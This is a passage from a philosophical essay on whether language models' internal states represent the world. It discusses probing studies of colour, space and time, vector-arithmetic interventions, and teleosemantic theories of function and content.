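Much simpler methods came close to these results. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, scored 0.23 on the first measure and 0.72 on the second. Simply counting which words occur within three words of each colour term scored 0.17 and 0.71. Abdou and colleagues call BERT markedly better than the counts, but it scored only slightly higher than fastText. Most of the colour structure they found can apparently be recovered from the words that occur near colour terms.

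The match was better for colour terms that often modify nouns, and for those that modify many different nouns. It was worse for terms that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", where the colour word hardly describes how anything looks. These differences are some evidence that the structure comes from people using the words to describe things they see. However, terms that occurred more often in sentences like "the banana is yellow" did not match any better.

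### Left, north and navy blue

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model that has learned how words relate to each other can work out a whole domain from a few examples. They represented directions with small grids of zeros containing a single 1, so a grid with the 1 at the top right was labelled "northeast". In one experiment, the prompt contained labelled examples of some directions, such as north and east, followed by a grid for a direction not among the examples, such as south. For colours, they used numerical colour codes instead of grids, and the examples might be mostly shades of red when the test colour was a blue. The model's weights did not change during these tests.

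Web pages contain many tables of colour codes, so a model might simply have memorised the answers. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. A quarter turn might put "north" where east should be and "east" where south should be, which changes every label but keeps the relations among them. In a third version they assigned the labels at random, which destroys the relations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these percentages of correct answers for concepts missing from the examples:

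| Domain | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up and similar terms | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 |

Four smaller GPT-2 models got between 6 and 14 per cent in the original worlds, no better than picking a direction word at random. The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its low scores are weak evidence about current models. Its equal performance in the rotated and original worlds is more informative, because it means GPT-3 must have used the relations among the words and not just remembered labels.

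But those relations fit a rotated world as well as the real one, as in the permutation argument, so they cannot determine which direction "north" refers to, and the examples in the prompt had to supply that. The grids were also text, so GPT-3 mapped words to patterns of characters rather than to directions in space.

### A map of the world in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map from a language model. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" through existing base models, mainly three sizes of Llama 2, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. Williams describes them as training language models on a tailored dataset of places and events, but in their own account they trained only probes, so any geography in the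 activations must have come from ordinary pretraining.

The researchers tested the probes on names left out of the probes' training. With the largest model, Llama-2-70b, the probes accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and 86 per cent within the United States, but only 36 per cent within New York City. Probes for time accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in the death dates of historical figures, 89 per cent in the release dates of songs, films and books, and 75 per cent in the dates of newspaper headlines. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

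A probe can also add geography that the model lacks. Suppose the activations recorded only which country each place was in. The probe could learn each country's location from its own training data and put every French place in the middle of France. It would score well even though the activations didn't record where any country was.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries from the probe's training. They measured the error for a place as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70b, withholding a country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model has its own geometry, which the probe must learn to convert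 into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result. For New York, withholding a whole borough raised the error to 0.433, not far from guessing.

They also found single neurons whose activation varied with place or date, and intervened on a few of them. In the smallest Llama 2 model, fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. Setting a "space neuron" to zero raised the loss most on the word "Europe" in a text that called Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss on that word rose by 1.97, so its probability fell to about a seventh of what it had been. These interventions show that the network uses the neurons, but not that it uses the distances on the map.

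These are all early results on models that are now old, and newer work has mostly refined the description of the geometry. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to the smallest Llama 2 model with Gurnee and Tegmark's data, using 29,503 songs, books and films and 17,381 American places. Its method fits several curved functions of the date, each of which a linear probe can predict from the activations, so the years can trace a curve through several dimensions instead of increasing along one straight direction. This richer geometry would make coincidence less plausible, but it does not settle what the states are about.

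### Whether shared structure is enough for reference

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard, a co-author of the colour study, believes that structure can secure reference. Williams cites his work as a reply to the octopus argument. If a second network, trained only on images, arranged its vectors for pictures of coconuts, ropes and bears in the same pattern as a language model's vectors for the words, a simple linear map could turn one arrangement into the other and pair each word with pictures of the right thing. On this view, text has already given the language model most of what reference requires. With enough structure, finding the map might not require any examples of matching pairs, just as the order of the distances was enough to match three vectors to three colours.

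This argument would be stronger if models generally converged on the same structure. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In Dalla Riva's summary (*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, 2026), general tasks, large capacity and a pressure towards simplicity together push models towards a shared statistical model of reality. If a network trained on pictures and one trained on words end up with similar structures, the obvious explanation is that the pictures and words have a common source in the world.

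Gröger and colleagues challenged the strongest version of the hypothesis in 2026. According to Dalla Riva, they found that much of the apparent agreement in overall shape was an artefact of scale, and that only the agreement in local neighbourhoods held up. For example, violet might be close to purple and lavender in two models that arrange more distant colours differently. This is still a correspondence, but it is less useful for Søgaard's argument, since a single linear map fits well only if the overall shapes are alike.

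The argument also has a gap that better alignment would not close. A map from words to pictures only leads to another representation, like the link from "football" to a stored image. The image network has a causal link to coconuts through cameras, but the language model has no such link of its own. It doesn't use the map either, since an outside researcher fits it and the model would produce the same text without it. A critic like Harnad could accept that the possibility of a map shows that the two patterns match, but deny that the match gives the words any reference.

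### Two rival explanations of a match

Williams describes two ways in which a model's states could correspond to a structure in the world without representing it. One is coincidence, since correspondences are easy to find. Coincidence probably does not explain the findings on colours and places, because the researchers specified the relations in advance and tested their maps on new cases.

The more serious possibility is that the states correspond to patterns in the use of words, and that these patterns correspond to the world. The model would then use only the match between its states and the words, and their match with the world would be a side effect. The success of fastText and simple counts with colours fits this explanation well. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) also points to evidence that word co-occurrences alone can recover some properties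 of maps. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier work by Louwerse and Benesh, who found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Word patterns can evidently match a map even when the place it shows does not exist.

Williams's requirement that the system exploit the correspondence is meant to exclude both possibilities. The standard example of exploitation is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other, so the connections among the cells correspond to distances in the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the brain runs through this network in advance to find a short path. The rat then reaches its goal because the connections match its surroundings, and it would get lost more often if they matched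 less well.

The example meets two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, is that later processing responds to the internal relations. Slight differences in colour between neurons fail this condition because nothing in the brain responds to them, even if they happen to match some pattern in the environment. The second, relevance to success, is that the system does its task well because its internal relations match those particular things. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the brain responded to the distances between its own patterns, their match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

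### Capitals by vector addition

Some of the best evidence on causal sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. Their title refers to word2vec, an older method of making word vectors in which subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads roughly to "queen". Merullo and colleagues studied how GPT2-Medium answers questions about capitals. They converted the activations at each layer into a prediction, as if the network ended there. For a question about the capital of Poland, the leading prediction in the middle layers was "Poland". At layer 19, one component of the network added a vector to the running total, and the leading prediction became "Warsaw":

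activation for "Poland" + capital vector ≈ activation for "Warsaw"

The researchers then copied this capital vector into the later layers while the model processed a repeated nonsense string, "table mug free China". Nothing in the string suggested capitals, but "Beijing" rose to the top of the model's predictions. Across 248 countries and territories, the intervention raised the correct capital from about tenth place to third on average. It put the correct capital first in 21.3 per cent of cases and had no real effect in about 37 per cent. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect the failures mostly involve countries that rarely appeared in the model's training text. The effect on capitals was weaker in a larger model, GPT-J.

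Williams takes this as suggestive evidence of causal sensitivity. When the intervention works, the added vector changes the answer in the right way for different countries. But a structural correspondence involves relations between vectors, and the experiment shows only that adding a certain vector has a certain effect. Williams has to speculate that the network works out the offset from "France" to "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". The intervention also had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, which suggests that this mechanism is at most part of how the model recalls capitals.

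The experiment provides no evidence about relevance to success. The step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" could reflect a relation between a country and a city or one between two words. Merullo and colleagues found that the same kind of addition turned "brown" into "Brown" and present-tense verbs into past-tense ones. It worked better for capitalisation, where it put the right answer first in 53.5 per cent of cases, than for capital cities. Capitalisation is purely a relation between strings of letters. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that the activations for a word like "boat" contain much more than its meaning, including its spelling and what it rhymes with. It proposes that arithmetic on meanings works only in the part of the activations that carries meaning. But it also reports that vector arithmetic can work for a word's first letter, and much more accurately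 than it does on unprocessed activations. Successful vector addition is therefore no sign that a state is about anything beyond the text.

### Moving cities on the internal map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to testing whether a mirrored relation is relevant to a model's success. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on two small models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2. They then gave GPT-Neo prompts of the form "[city] is located in the country of" and examined its prediction for the next word. At the twelfth layer, they changed the city's activation in 80 small steps, either towards or away from the activation that the probe would read as the city's true location.

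Moving the activations away from the true locations reduced the share of correct answers by about 50 percentage points, to almost zero, while moving them closer raised it by only 0.18 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its limit, so better coordinates could not help much.

The lopsided result also has a more mundane explanation. With a probe that uses squared error, steps towards the true location get smaller as the error shrinks, while steps away get larger as it grows. After 80 steps away, the activation may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and the model might fail for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues did find that random noise made no difference in a related task, in which a separate classifier named the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. In that task they also moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina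 and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. This is better evidence that the coordinates matter than the collapse in accuracy is, because the change was specific to the new location.

Williams has two further reservations. First, Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the right country, but Williams holds that pretraining sets a different goal, to produce probable text, and neither model was trained on human feedback. Second, they manipulated only the internal map's match with real geography. Moving a city on that map probably also changes the map's match with word statistics, because cities in the same country tend to occur near the same words.

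Williams therefore proposes an experiment to separate the two, using cases where the word statistics don't match the facts. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". A researcher would adjust the geometry of one layer in two ways. One adjustment would bring the relations among the vectors closer to the real relations between countries and their capitals, and the other would bring them closer to the pattern of which names occur together. The researcher would then measure how each adjustment affected the model's predictions across many contexts.

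A base model would be judged by how much probability it gives to likely text, even where that text is false. Even by this measure, matching the facts could matter more than matching word statistics, because a network might work out the true capital first and then adjust for a writer who knows little geography. If it does, then at some layer a closer match with the facts should improve prediction more than a closer match with the word statistics, and weakening the match with the facts should do more damage than weakening the match with the word statistics. Weakening is probably the more practical test, since Chen and colleagues could hardly improve GPT-Neo's answers at all.

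The outcome would depend on which word statistics the researcher chose as the rival explanation for a model's success. Counts of names that occur together are a weak rival, because a network can also learn what usually follows "the capital of Australia is", which is presumably "Canberra". The more context the statistics include, the harder they are to separate from the facts. Statistics that include all the context are the probabilities that pretraining rewards, and no adjustment could improve on them. The experiment could therefore rule out particular word statistics as the explanation, but not word statistics in general.

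## How a history of selection could make an internal state right or wrong

Williams would judge a base model by how probable its text is, even where the text is false, because on Williams's view a system succeeds when it does what its evolution or training reinforced. This view belongs to teleosemantics, which explains content through functions. The philosopher Ruth Millikan set out one version in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Fred Dretske another in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Both wrote mainly about animals and people, but if their approach carries over to language models, training could supply the standard of correctness that correlation and structural correspondence lack.

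### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but the heart's function is to pump, and this does not seem to depend on anyone's purposes. The most widely accepted explanation of such functions is the selected-effects theory. *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* (Jacob) defines a trait's function as the effect that explains why earlier examples of the trait kept being reproduced. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring with similar hearts. The noise did not help them do this, so making it is not a function of the heart.

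A heart's history fixes its function, so a heart that has stopped beating still has that function and is failing to perform it. A stone doesn't pump blood either, but it isn't failing, because pumping blood was never its function. Millikan applied the same idea to language. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Millikan took the function of the imperative mood to be getting the hearer to comply, and held that a linguistic device can have a function even when it fails to perform it. "Close the door" therefore keeps its function even if the hearer doesn't comply.

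### How a detector can be mistaken

Animals have neurons that respond to edges because similar neurons in their ancestors responded to real edges, which helped those ancestors with tasks such as finding food. On the selected-effects theory, the function of these neurons is to respond to real edges. When a neuron becomes active at the illusory border of a Kanizsa triangle, there is no real edge there, so Coelho Mollo and Millière count its activity as misrepresentation. The neuron's activity represents only some of the things that can cause it, because only some of them explain why animals have the neuron.

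Dretske reached a similar position after first trying to do without functions. In 1981 he held that a signal s carries information about a property F only if F is certain given the signal, or P(F | s) = 1. As Jacob explains, it is hard to see how such a signal could ever be wrong. Dretske's later theory added that a state represents F only if it has the function of indicating F. Millikan objected that carrying information cannot be a function, because a trait's function is one of its effects, while carrying information depends on what caused the state. Karen Neander and others defended informational functions. Their position is reasonable if a neuron's function is to respond to edges, since responding is something the neuron does, and past responses affected survival.

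This disagreement affects where one would look in a neural network. On Dretske's and Neander's approach, one would look at what a state responds to, while Millikan's approach gives more weight to what later processes do with the state.

A detector can also have a function that it rarely fulfils. Suppose an animal has an internal alarm that makes it run for cover whenever it hears rustling, but only 5 rustles in 100 come from a predator and the rest come from wind. Each false alarm takes away a few seconds of feeding, but ignoring a predator even once could be fatal. The alarm persisted because of the 5 real cases, so on a selected-effects theory it represents a predator and is wrong 95 per cent of the time it goes off. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise note that many false alarms can be worth tolerating to avoid ever missing a predator. A theory based on correlation alone would more naturally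 imply that the alarm represents wind.

### What the frog's state is about

A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that fly past. Around most ponds, many of these are flies, and flies are food. The state inside the frog that triggers the tongue therefore evolved in response to flies, food and small dark moving things all at once. The three candidates for its content give different verdicts on particular snaps:

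| What the frog snaps at | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A small, dark, edible flying beetle | mistaken | correct | correct |
| A black bead swinging on a thread | mistaken | mistaken | correct |

Williams asks which property of the things frogs snapped at explains why the habit persisted. Snapping at small dark things helped frogs only because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, so a frog that catches a bead has made a mistake. Williams leaves the choice between flies and food open, but the same test seems to favour food. Frogs would have kept the habit if the insects had been edible beetles, but would have gained nothing from flies they could not digest. Millikan also favoured food, but for a different reason. The mechanisms that use the state, such as those for swallowing and digestion, can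 do their jobs only if the snap delivers something to eat.

*A Mark of the Mental* (Neander, 2017) defends the remaining candidate, using toads instead of frogs. According to the summary in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), toads evolved perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with these states caught more flies. For Neander, the states represent the features they evolved to respond to. On this view, a toad's visual system works correctly when it responds to a bead, even though the toad gets no food. The state could misrepresent only in less common ways, such as when an injury activates it while nothing is moving.

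One could also accept that a frog's state has no more precise content than this. Frogs don't need to distinguish flies from food, and Coelho Mollo and Millière consider traditional worries about determinacy misguided if theories of content are meant to serve scientific explanation. This position is harder to maintain for a language model, because the dispute is over whether one of its states is about, say, a city or the usual way of writing about that city.

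### Shea's three stabilising processes

Language models have no offspring, so a theory of functions that recognised only natural selection would hardly apply to them. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a broader account. It starts from outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. A squirrel, for example, will get to the nuts in a bird feeder by crawling along a thin branch, recovering its balance in the wind and getting past a collar meant to keep squirrels out. A constantly shaking ball might also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but Shea does not count this as robust because the ball shakes in the same way whatever the input.

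A robust outcome becomes what Shea calls a task function if something has also stabilised it, so that producing the outcome in the past has made the system more likely to produce it again. There are three such processes:

- Natural selection stabilises an outcome over generations, when animals that produce it leave more descendants.
- Persistence stabilises an outcome within a single life, when producing it keeps the animal alive to produce it again. The review *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* gives the example of earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil more suitable for earthworms.
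- Learning from feedback stabilises an outcome when good results reinforce the behaviour that led to them.

Shea illustrates all three with Jayla, an imaginary mountain chickadee that returns to food it has hidden. Chickadees evolved this ability, finding food has kept Jayla alive, and Jayla has learned from success to do it again. Any one of these would make finding the food a stabilised function, so a function does not need an evolutionary history.

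Jayla's behaviour has a function, but that alone does not give any state in the bird's brain a content. On Shea's theory, a state's content depends on how the state helps explain the bird's success. If a state guides Jayla to the food because it corresponds to where the food is, it represents that location. The state is wrong when it corresponds to a place where there is no food.

Shea also allows deliberate design as a basis for task functions, and developers usually want language models to give true answers. But a standard that came only from the developers' intentions would make the content of a model's internal states depend on people outside the model, so learning is the more promising source for anyone who wants intrinsic meaning.

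### Gradient descent compared with natural selection

Gradient descent is the technical name for the process that adjusts the weights in pretraining. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this is similar enough to natural selection to satisfy teleosemantics. In their view, a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, just as a biological trait gets its function from whatever explains its selection. The two processes compare as follows:

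| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Traits across a population | The weights of one network over time |
| Source of variation | Random mutation | A calculation of which changes would lower the loss |
| What remains | Traits that helped animals survive and reproduce | Weights that help the network predict |
| Copying | Offspring inherit genes | None, since the program overwrites the old weights |

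A model with a single weight w shows how both kinds of process can reach the same result. Let the loss be (w − 3)², so that a weight of 1 gives a loss of 4. A selection process might create variants with weights of 0.6, 1 and 1.4, find that their losses are 5.76, 4 and 2.56, and keep only the variant with the lowest loss. Gradient descent instead calculates the slope of the loss at the current weight, 2(w − 3) = −4, and moves the weight in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

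1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4

No variant with a weight of 0.6 ever existed, so there was nothing to eliminate.

Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that mutation is random and gradient descent is not, but they think this makes no difference to teleosemantics, because both processes create "a clear sense of a goal". This reason is doubtful because natural selection has no goal, and much of the appeal of the selected-effects theory is that it explains functions without one. A better reason is that the theory depends only on which effect explains why a trait persists. The weight in the example is 1.4 because of how weights in that region affect the loss, and this explanation does not require the alternatives to have existed.

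A biologist might still refuse to call this selection, since nothing is competing. Learning is a closer comparison. Shea describes experiments in which people wear goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees. When they first reach for a target, they miss by nearly that much, but over a series of trials they learn to reach it again. When they take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction. Their errors direct the adjustment, much as the slope of the loss directs gradient descent, and all the changes happen in one brain. If this kind of learning can give states functions, the lack of random variation should not prevent gradient descent from doing so.

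Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, find a closer match between evolution and a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The learner picks responses at random, with chances proportional to their weights, and increases the weight of a response that succeeds. If two responses start with a weight of 1 and success raises one of them to 2, the learner will pick that one with probability 2/3. A population behaves the same way. If it starts with one animal of each of two types, and one of them has a single offspring of its own type, that type will make up two-thirds of the population.

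In pretraining, the program takes the next token from the text and raises its probability, whatever the model would have chosen. Grzankowski and colleagues describe this in terms of reinforcement, but the model does not try out a response and then receive a reward. A base model can therefore learn to continue a sentence with "Poland" without ever having produced that continuation, which fits poorly with a theory that appeals to past outcomes. However, softmax gives every token some probability, and the update tends to strengthen whatever in the network already favoured "Poland". Past contributions to good predictions therefore help explain why the network makes similar contributions later. This probably counts as learning from feedback, though it stretches the idea of repeating an earlier outcome.

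The absence of copying is a problem only for a strict reading of Jacob's definition, which mentions reproduction. Requiring reproduction would also mean denying that much of what a single animal learns has a function, because a brain changes its connections in place. Coelho Mollo and Millière define functions by what explains a trait's persistence, which covers both animal learning and model training. They also point out that developers make many choices in designing a model, so there is some selection in the ordinary sense.

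It is less obvious how internal states acquire functions. Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to weights, but they believe that patterns of activation represent the world. Weights persist through training, while a particular activation lasts only as long as the model is processing a text. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a helpful distinction between replicators and interactors, drawn by the biologist and philosopher David Hull. Replicators, such as genes, are the units that organisms copy and pass on. Interactors, such as whole animals, engage with the world and thereby affect which replicators spread. Grzankowski and colleagues compare genes with tokens and the organised whole with sentences, but one can also apply the distinction inside the network. The weights are then the replicators, because training retains them, and the activations are the interactors, because they produce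 the predictions that the loss measures.

On this view, a type of activation has a function if the weights that produce it persisted partly because it improved predictions. Likewise, a neuron's activity has a function because evolution or learning preserved the wiring that produces it. Some patterns may be by-products, like the noise of the heart, and so have no function. Intervening on a finished model shows what a pattern does now, but its function depends on what it did during training. Researchers could investigate that by repeating the intervention on versions of the model saved at earlier stages. But even a pattern that always lowered the loss might have done so only by tracking habits of writing, so this account does not yet show that any state has a function that involves the world.

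### A model with the right weights by accident

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a freak event creating Swampman, a creature identical, molecule for molecule, to a living person. Swampman would walk and talk like that person but would have no ancestors and would never have learned anything. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes that under teleosemantics, Swampman's states seem to have no functions, and so no content, because they have no history of selection. It calls this "an arguably bad result".

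Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a similar case called Swamp LLM. A developer trains one model in the usual way, including post-training. Another model has never received any data, but its random starting weights happen to be identical to the trained model's final weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the accidental model's states have no content, whether or not the trained model's states do. When it comes into existence, the accidental model has no causal connection to the world. It also has no functions, so nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures.

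The accidental model would not lack a causal connection to the world for long. Its weights match the facts about nuclear reactors by coincidence, so they carry no information about reactors. But once it processes a genuine news report of a reactor shutting down, its activations carry information about the shutdown, much as the trained model's would. The conclusion that the accidental model's states have no content therefore depends mainly on their lack of functions.

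Companies run copies of a trained model on many machines. Each copy has its weights because of the original training, so it is not a Swamp LLM, and a historical theory can therefore assign it the same contents as the original.

Opponents reply that the trained and accidental models behave identically. The accidental model gives each continuation of a prompt the same probability as the trained model does. A probe trained on one would work as well on the other, and every intervention would have the same effect on both. If content helps to explain behaviour, it is strange for only one of them to have it. The philosopher Cao observes that historical theories conflict with many people's intuitions about Swampman and fit poorly with the practice of cognitive scientists and neuroscientists, who posit representations freely.

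However, identical behaviour does not show that two models' internal states have the same content. A perfect forgery of a banknote buys the same goods as a real one, but it is still a forgery because of its origin. Anyone who answers the permutation argument by appealing to causes already accepts that identical models can have states about different things. But it is harder to accept that one of two identical models has states with no content at all.

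Coelho Mollo and Millière soften the verdict by allowing that even a little fine-tuning would begin to give the accidental model functions. This may explain part of the intuition about Swampman, who would start learning immediately. But fine-tuning might hardly change the weights, so the model's states could gain content with almost no change in how the model works. Presumably, only the states that fine-tuning reinforced would gain it.

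They also consider a model that has only been pretrained but happens to have the same weights as a post-trained model. On their view, any content it has must come from what pretraining can establish. States that get their content from post-training in the post-trained model would therefore have no content in this one.

Forward-looking theories could avoid these verdicts by basing functions on the present and future. On such a theory, a trait's function is what it tends to contribute to some goal, such as survival. Swampman's heart would have the function of pumping because pumping would keep him alive. Williams mentions work by Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini, who connect functions with regular contributions to an organism's goals. Such theories suit animals better than language models, because a model does not need to predict well to go on existing. Users might keep a useful model in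 service longer, but then its functions would depend on what they wanted from it.

Using something for a purpose may not be enough to give it that function. Grzankowski and colleagues compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers changed it to suit children, for example by adding colours. WD-40 was originally made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers have apparently not changed the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues think it is still just a water displacer. By the same reasoning, people could use a Swamp LLM to answer questions for years without giving it that function, unless someone adjusted it in response to its answers.

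Structural correspondence alone does not replace history in Williams's account. The accidental model's internal relations match the relations among real cities as well as the trained model's do, but Williams requires the match to explain success, and takes the standard of success from training, which the accidental model lacks. A researcher could instead choose a task, such as naming capitals correctly, and test whether the match helps the model perform it. Williams notes that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding is content to stipulate a task in this way. This is a sensible method for studying networks, but the researcher supplies the standard of correctness, so it cannot establish intrinsic meaning. History is therefore hard to replace for anyone who wants a model's states to be right or wrong independently of its users and investigators.

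### Whether selection presupposes the use it explains

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a different difficulty, about how a system could come to represent anything. Wu accepts that natural selection works without representations, but holds that selection gives a state content only if something also uses the state in the right way. Many physical states vary with their surroundings, but the frog's state is a candidate for content because it guides the frog's behaviour. Wu argues that the explanation therefore begins with animals that already have mechanisms organised to use states as guides. Explaining those mechanisms by selection too would presuppose some earlier organised use, which would also need explaining.

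Wu considers two ways of stopping this regress. One is to say that the organisation is innate, but that only moves the question to the animal's ancestors. The other is to describe the neurons in purely physical terms, but that does not explain why any of their states count as representations. Wu compares this to using genetic replication to explain how the first replicator appeared. Wu's objection is that teleosemantics leaves the origin of representation unexplained. The theory could still be right about what gives an existing representation its particular content, and Wu does not say otherwise. Wu thinks language models make the question urgent because they perform so well without clearly having made the transition to representation.

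The regress arises only if the earliest use already involves representation, and it is not clear that it must. Imagine an ancestor of the frog in which a cell that reacts to dark spots happens to be connected to a muscle in the mouth. When a fly passes, the mouth sometimes closes on it. The cell's activity has no function or content yet. But animals with this connection eat slightly better and leave more offspring. After many generations, animals have the connection because it helped their ancestors catch flies. The cell's activity now has a function, which it can fail to fulfil, although the muscle never had to treat the signal as being about anything.

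Wu could answer that this explains how a causal arrangement spread, but not why it amounts to representation. A teleosemantic theorist would say that, at the most basic level, representing is having such a function and use. They disagree partly about which states the theory needs to explain. Wu is interested in states whose errors are failures within the system's own organisation, not merely mismatches that an observer notices. A frog that swallows a bead has failed by the standard of its evolutionary history, but perhaps nothing in the frog registers the failure. If representation requires that something in the frog register it, a history of selection is not enough.

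Neural networks are a useful test of the objection because researchers can observe their development from the start. Before training, later layers already react to activations in earlier ones, but the weights are random and the reactions serve no purpose. Gradient descent then adjusts all the layers together. A pattern in an early layer improves predictions only once later layers respond to it suitably, and training reinforces those responses because they help. The same updates can therefore produce both organised use and function, so neither has to come first. Wu could accept this and still doubt that the result is representation in the richer sense. Wu calls states that compress regularities in data "statistical encodings", and considers it an open question whether a network's use of them ever depends on what they are about.

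## What next-token prediction selects for

If gradient descent gives functions to the states that improve prediction, we still have to work out what those functions are. Suppose a state in a base model helps it continue sentences about capital cities. Its function might be to track which city is the capital of a country, or to track which name people write after "the capital of". A function is world-involving if fulfilling it depends on how things are outside the text. The first function is clearly world-involving, but the second is not obviously so. Because people nearly always name the correct capital, a correlation between the state and the facts does not show which function the state has.

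### The case for functions about words only

The argument against world-involving functions from pretraining has three premises:

- A model's training history determines the functions of its internal states.
- Pretraining reinforces only one outcome, a high probability for the token that comes next.
- If training reinforces only an outcome that concerns words, the states that help produce it have only functions that concern words.

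If all three premises are true, a base model can represent words, grammar and patterns of use, but not reactors or cities. Williams accepts the premises about history and reinforcement, and concludes that the task of a base model as a whole is to produce probable text. He leaves open whether parts of the model have other functions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* goes further, concluding that activations in pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together. The paper does not treat this as a limit on what models can do, because it also argues that a system could understand things without states directed at the world.

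Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for words, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*. Following Millikan, Mallory looks at how later processes use a representation. On this analysis, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears and directs a response to them. Mallory also argues that transforming one embedding into another corresponds to transforming what they describe, so the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" would presumably lead from one word's contexts to the other's. But the analysis covers only one algorithm for making embeddings, and the middle layers of a large model may use their states in ways that this algorithm does not.

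*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* rejects the argument that a model can't be sensitive to meaning because it was trained only to predict missing words. The vectors that networks learn through prediction have turned out to be useful for many other tasks that depend on meaning, such as translation and working out which sense of a word a writer intends. What a system was trained to do is therefore a poor guide to what it can do. This reply doesn't address the argument from functions, because a system can do something well without having that function, just as a stone can hold a door open.

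Williams illustrates the premise about reinforcement by imagining that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people hear of the move at first, so most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model trained before the move does the same. It now fails if its task is to name capitals, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams holds that pretraining supports the second description, because it would make no difference to the training process that a likely continuation was false.

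The example concerns only the model's output, however, and a state inside the model could still be mistaken. Suppose the model has a state whose function is to track the capital of Poland. After the move, that state misrepresents Kraków's status but still leads to an excellent prediction, because the writers are mistaken in the same way. Similarly, an animal can survive a day when it misperceives something it sees. So the moved capital shows that predicting text and naming capitals are different tasks, but it doesn't rule out that something in the model has the function of tracking capitals.

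Next-token prediction does not on its own produce states about things like cities or reactors. Suppose a program prints strings of invented words, such as "ka", "lo" and "mi", according to a grammar, and the words don't stand for anything. A developer could train a network on these strings with the same loss and the same method of adjusting the weights. The network would learn to predict them, but its states could hardly be about cities or reactors. If training on other text does produce such states, they must depend partly on how that text was produced.

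Even this network might have a state about something other than words. Suppose the program has a hidden switch. In one position, "lo" follows "ka" 90 per cent of the time and "mi" follows it 10 per cent, and in the other the figures are reversed. If both positions are equally likely, a network that ignores the switch has an average loss of 0.693 on the word after "ka". A network that infers the position from earlier strings can reduce this to 0.325. Training would therefore strongly favour a state that tracks the switch, which is part of a computer and not part of the text. The words would still mean nothing, so a state can track something that none of the words refer to.

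### Functions that come from use

Some philosophers who otherwise accept much of teleosemantics reject the premise that training history determines function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that language models are artefacts, and that people's intentions should therefore help determine their functions. On this proposal, a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for something, so a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

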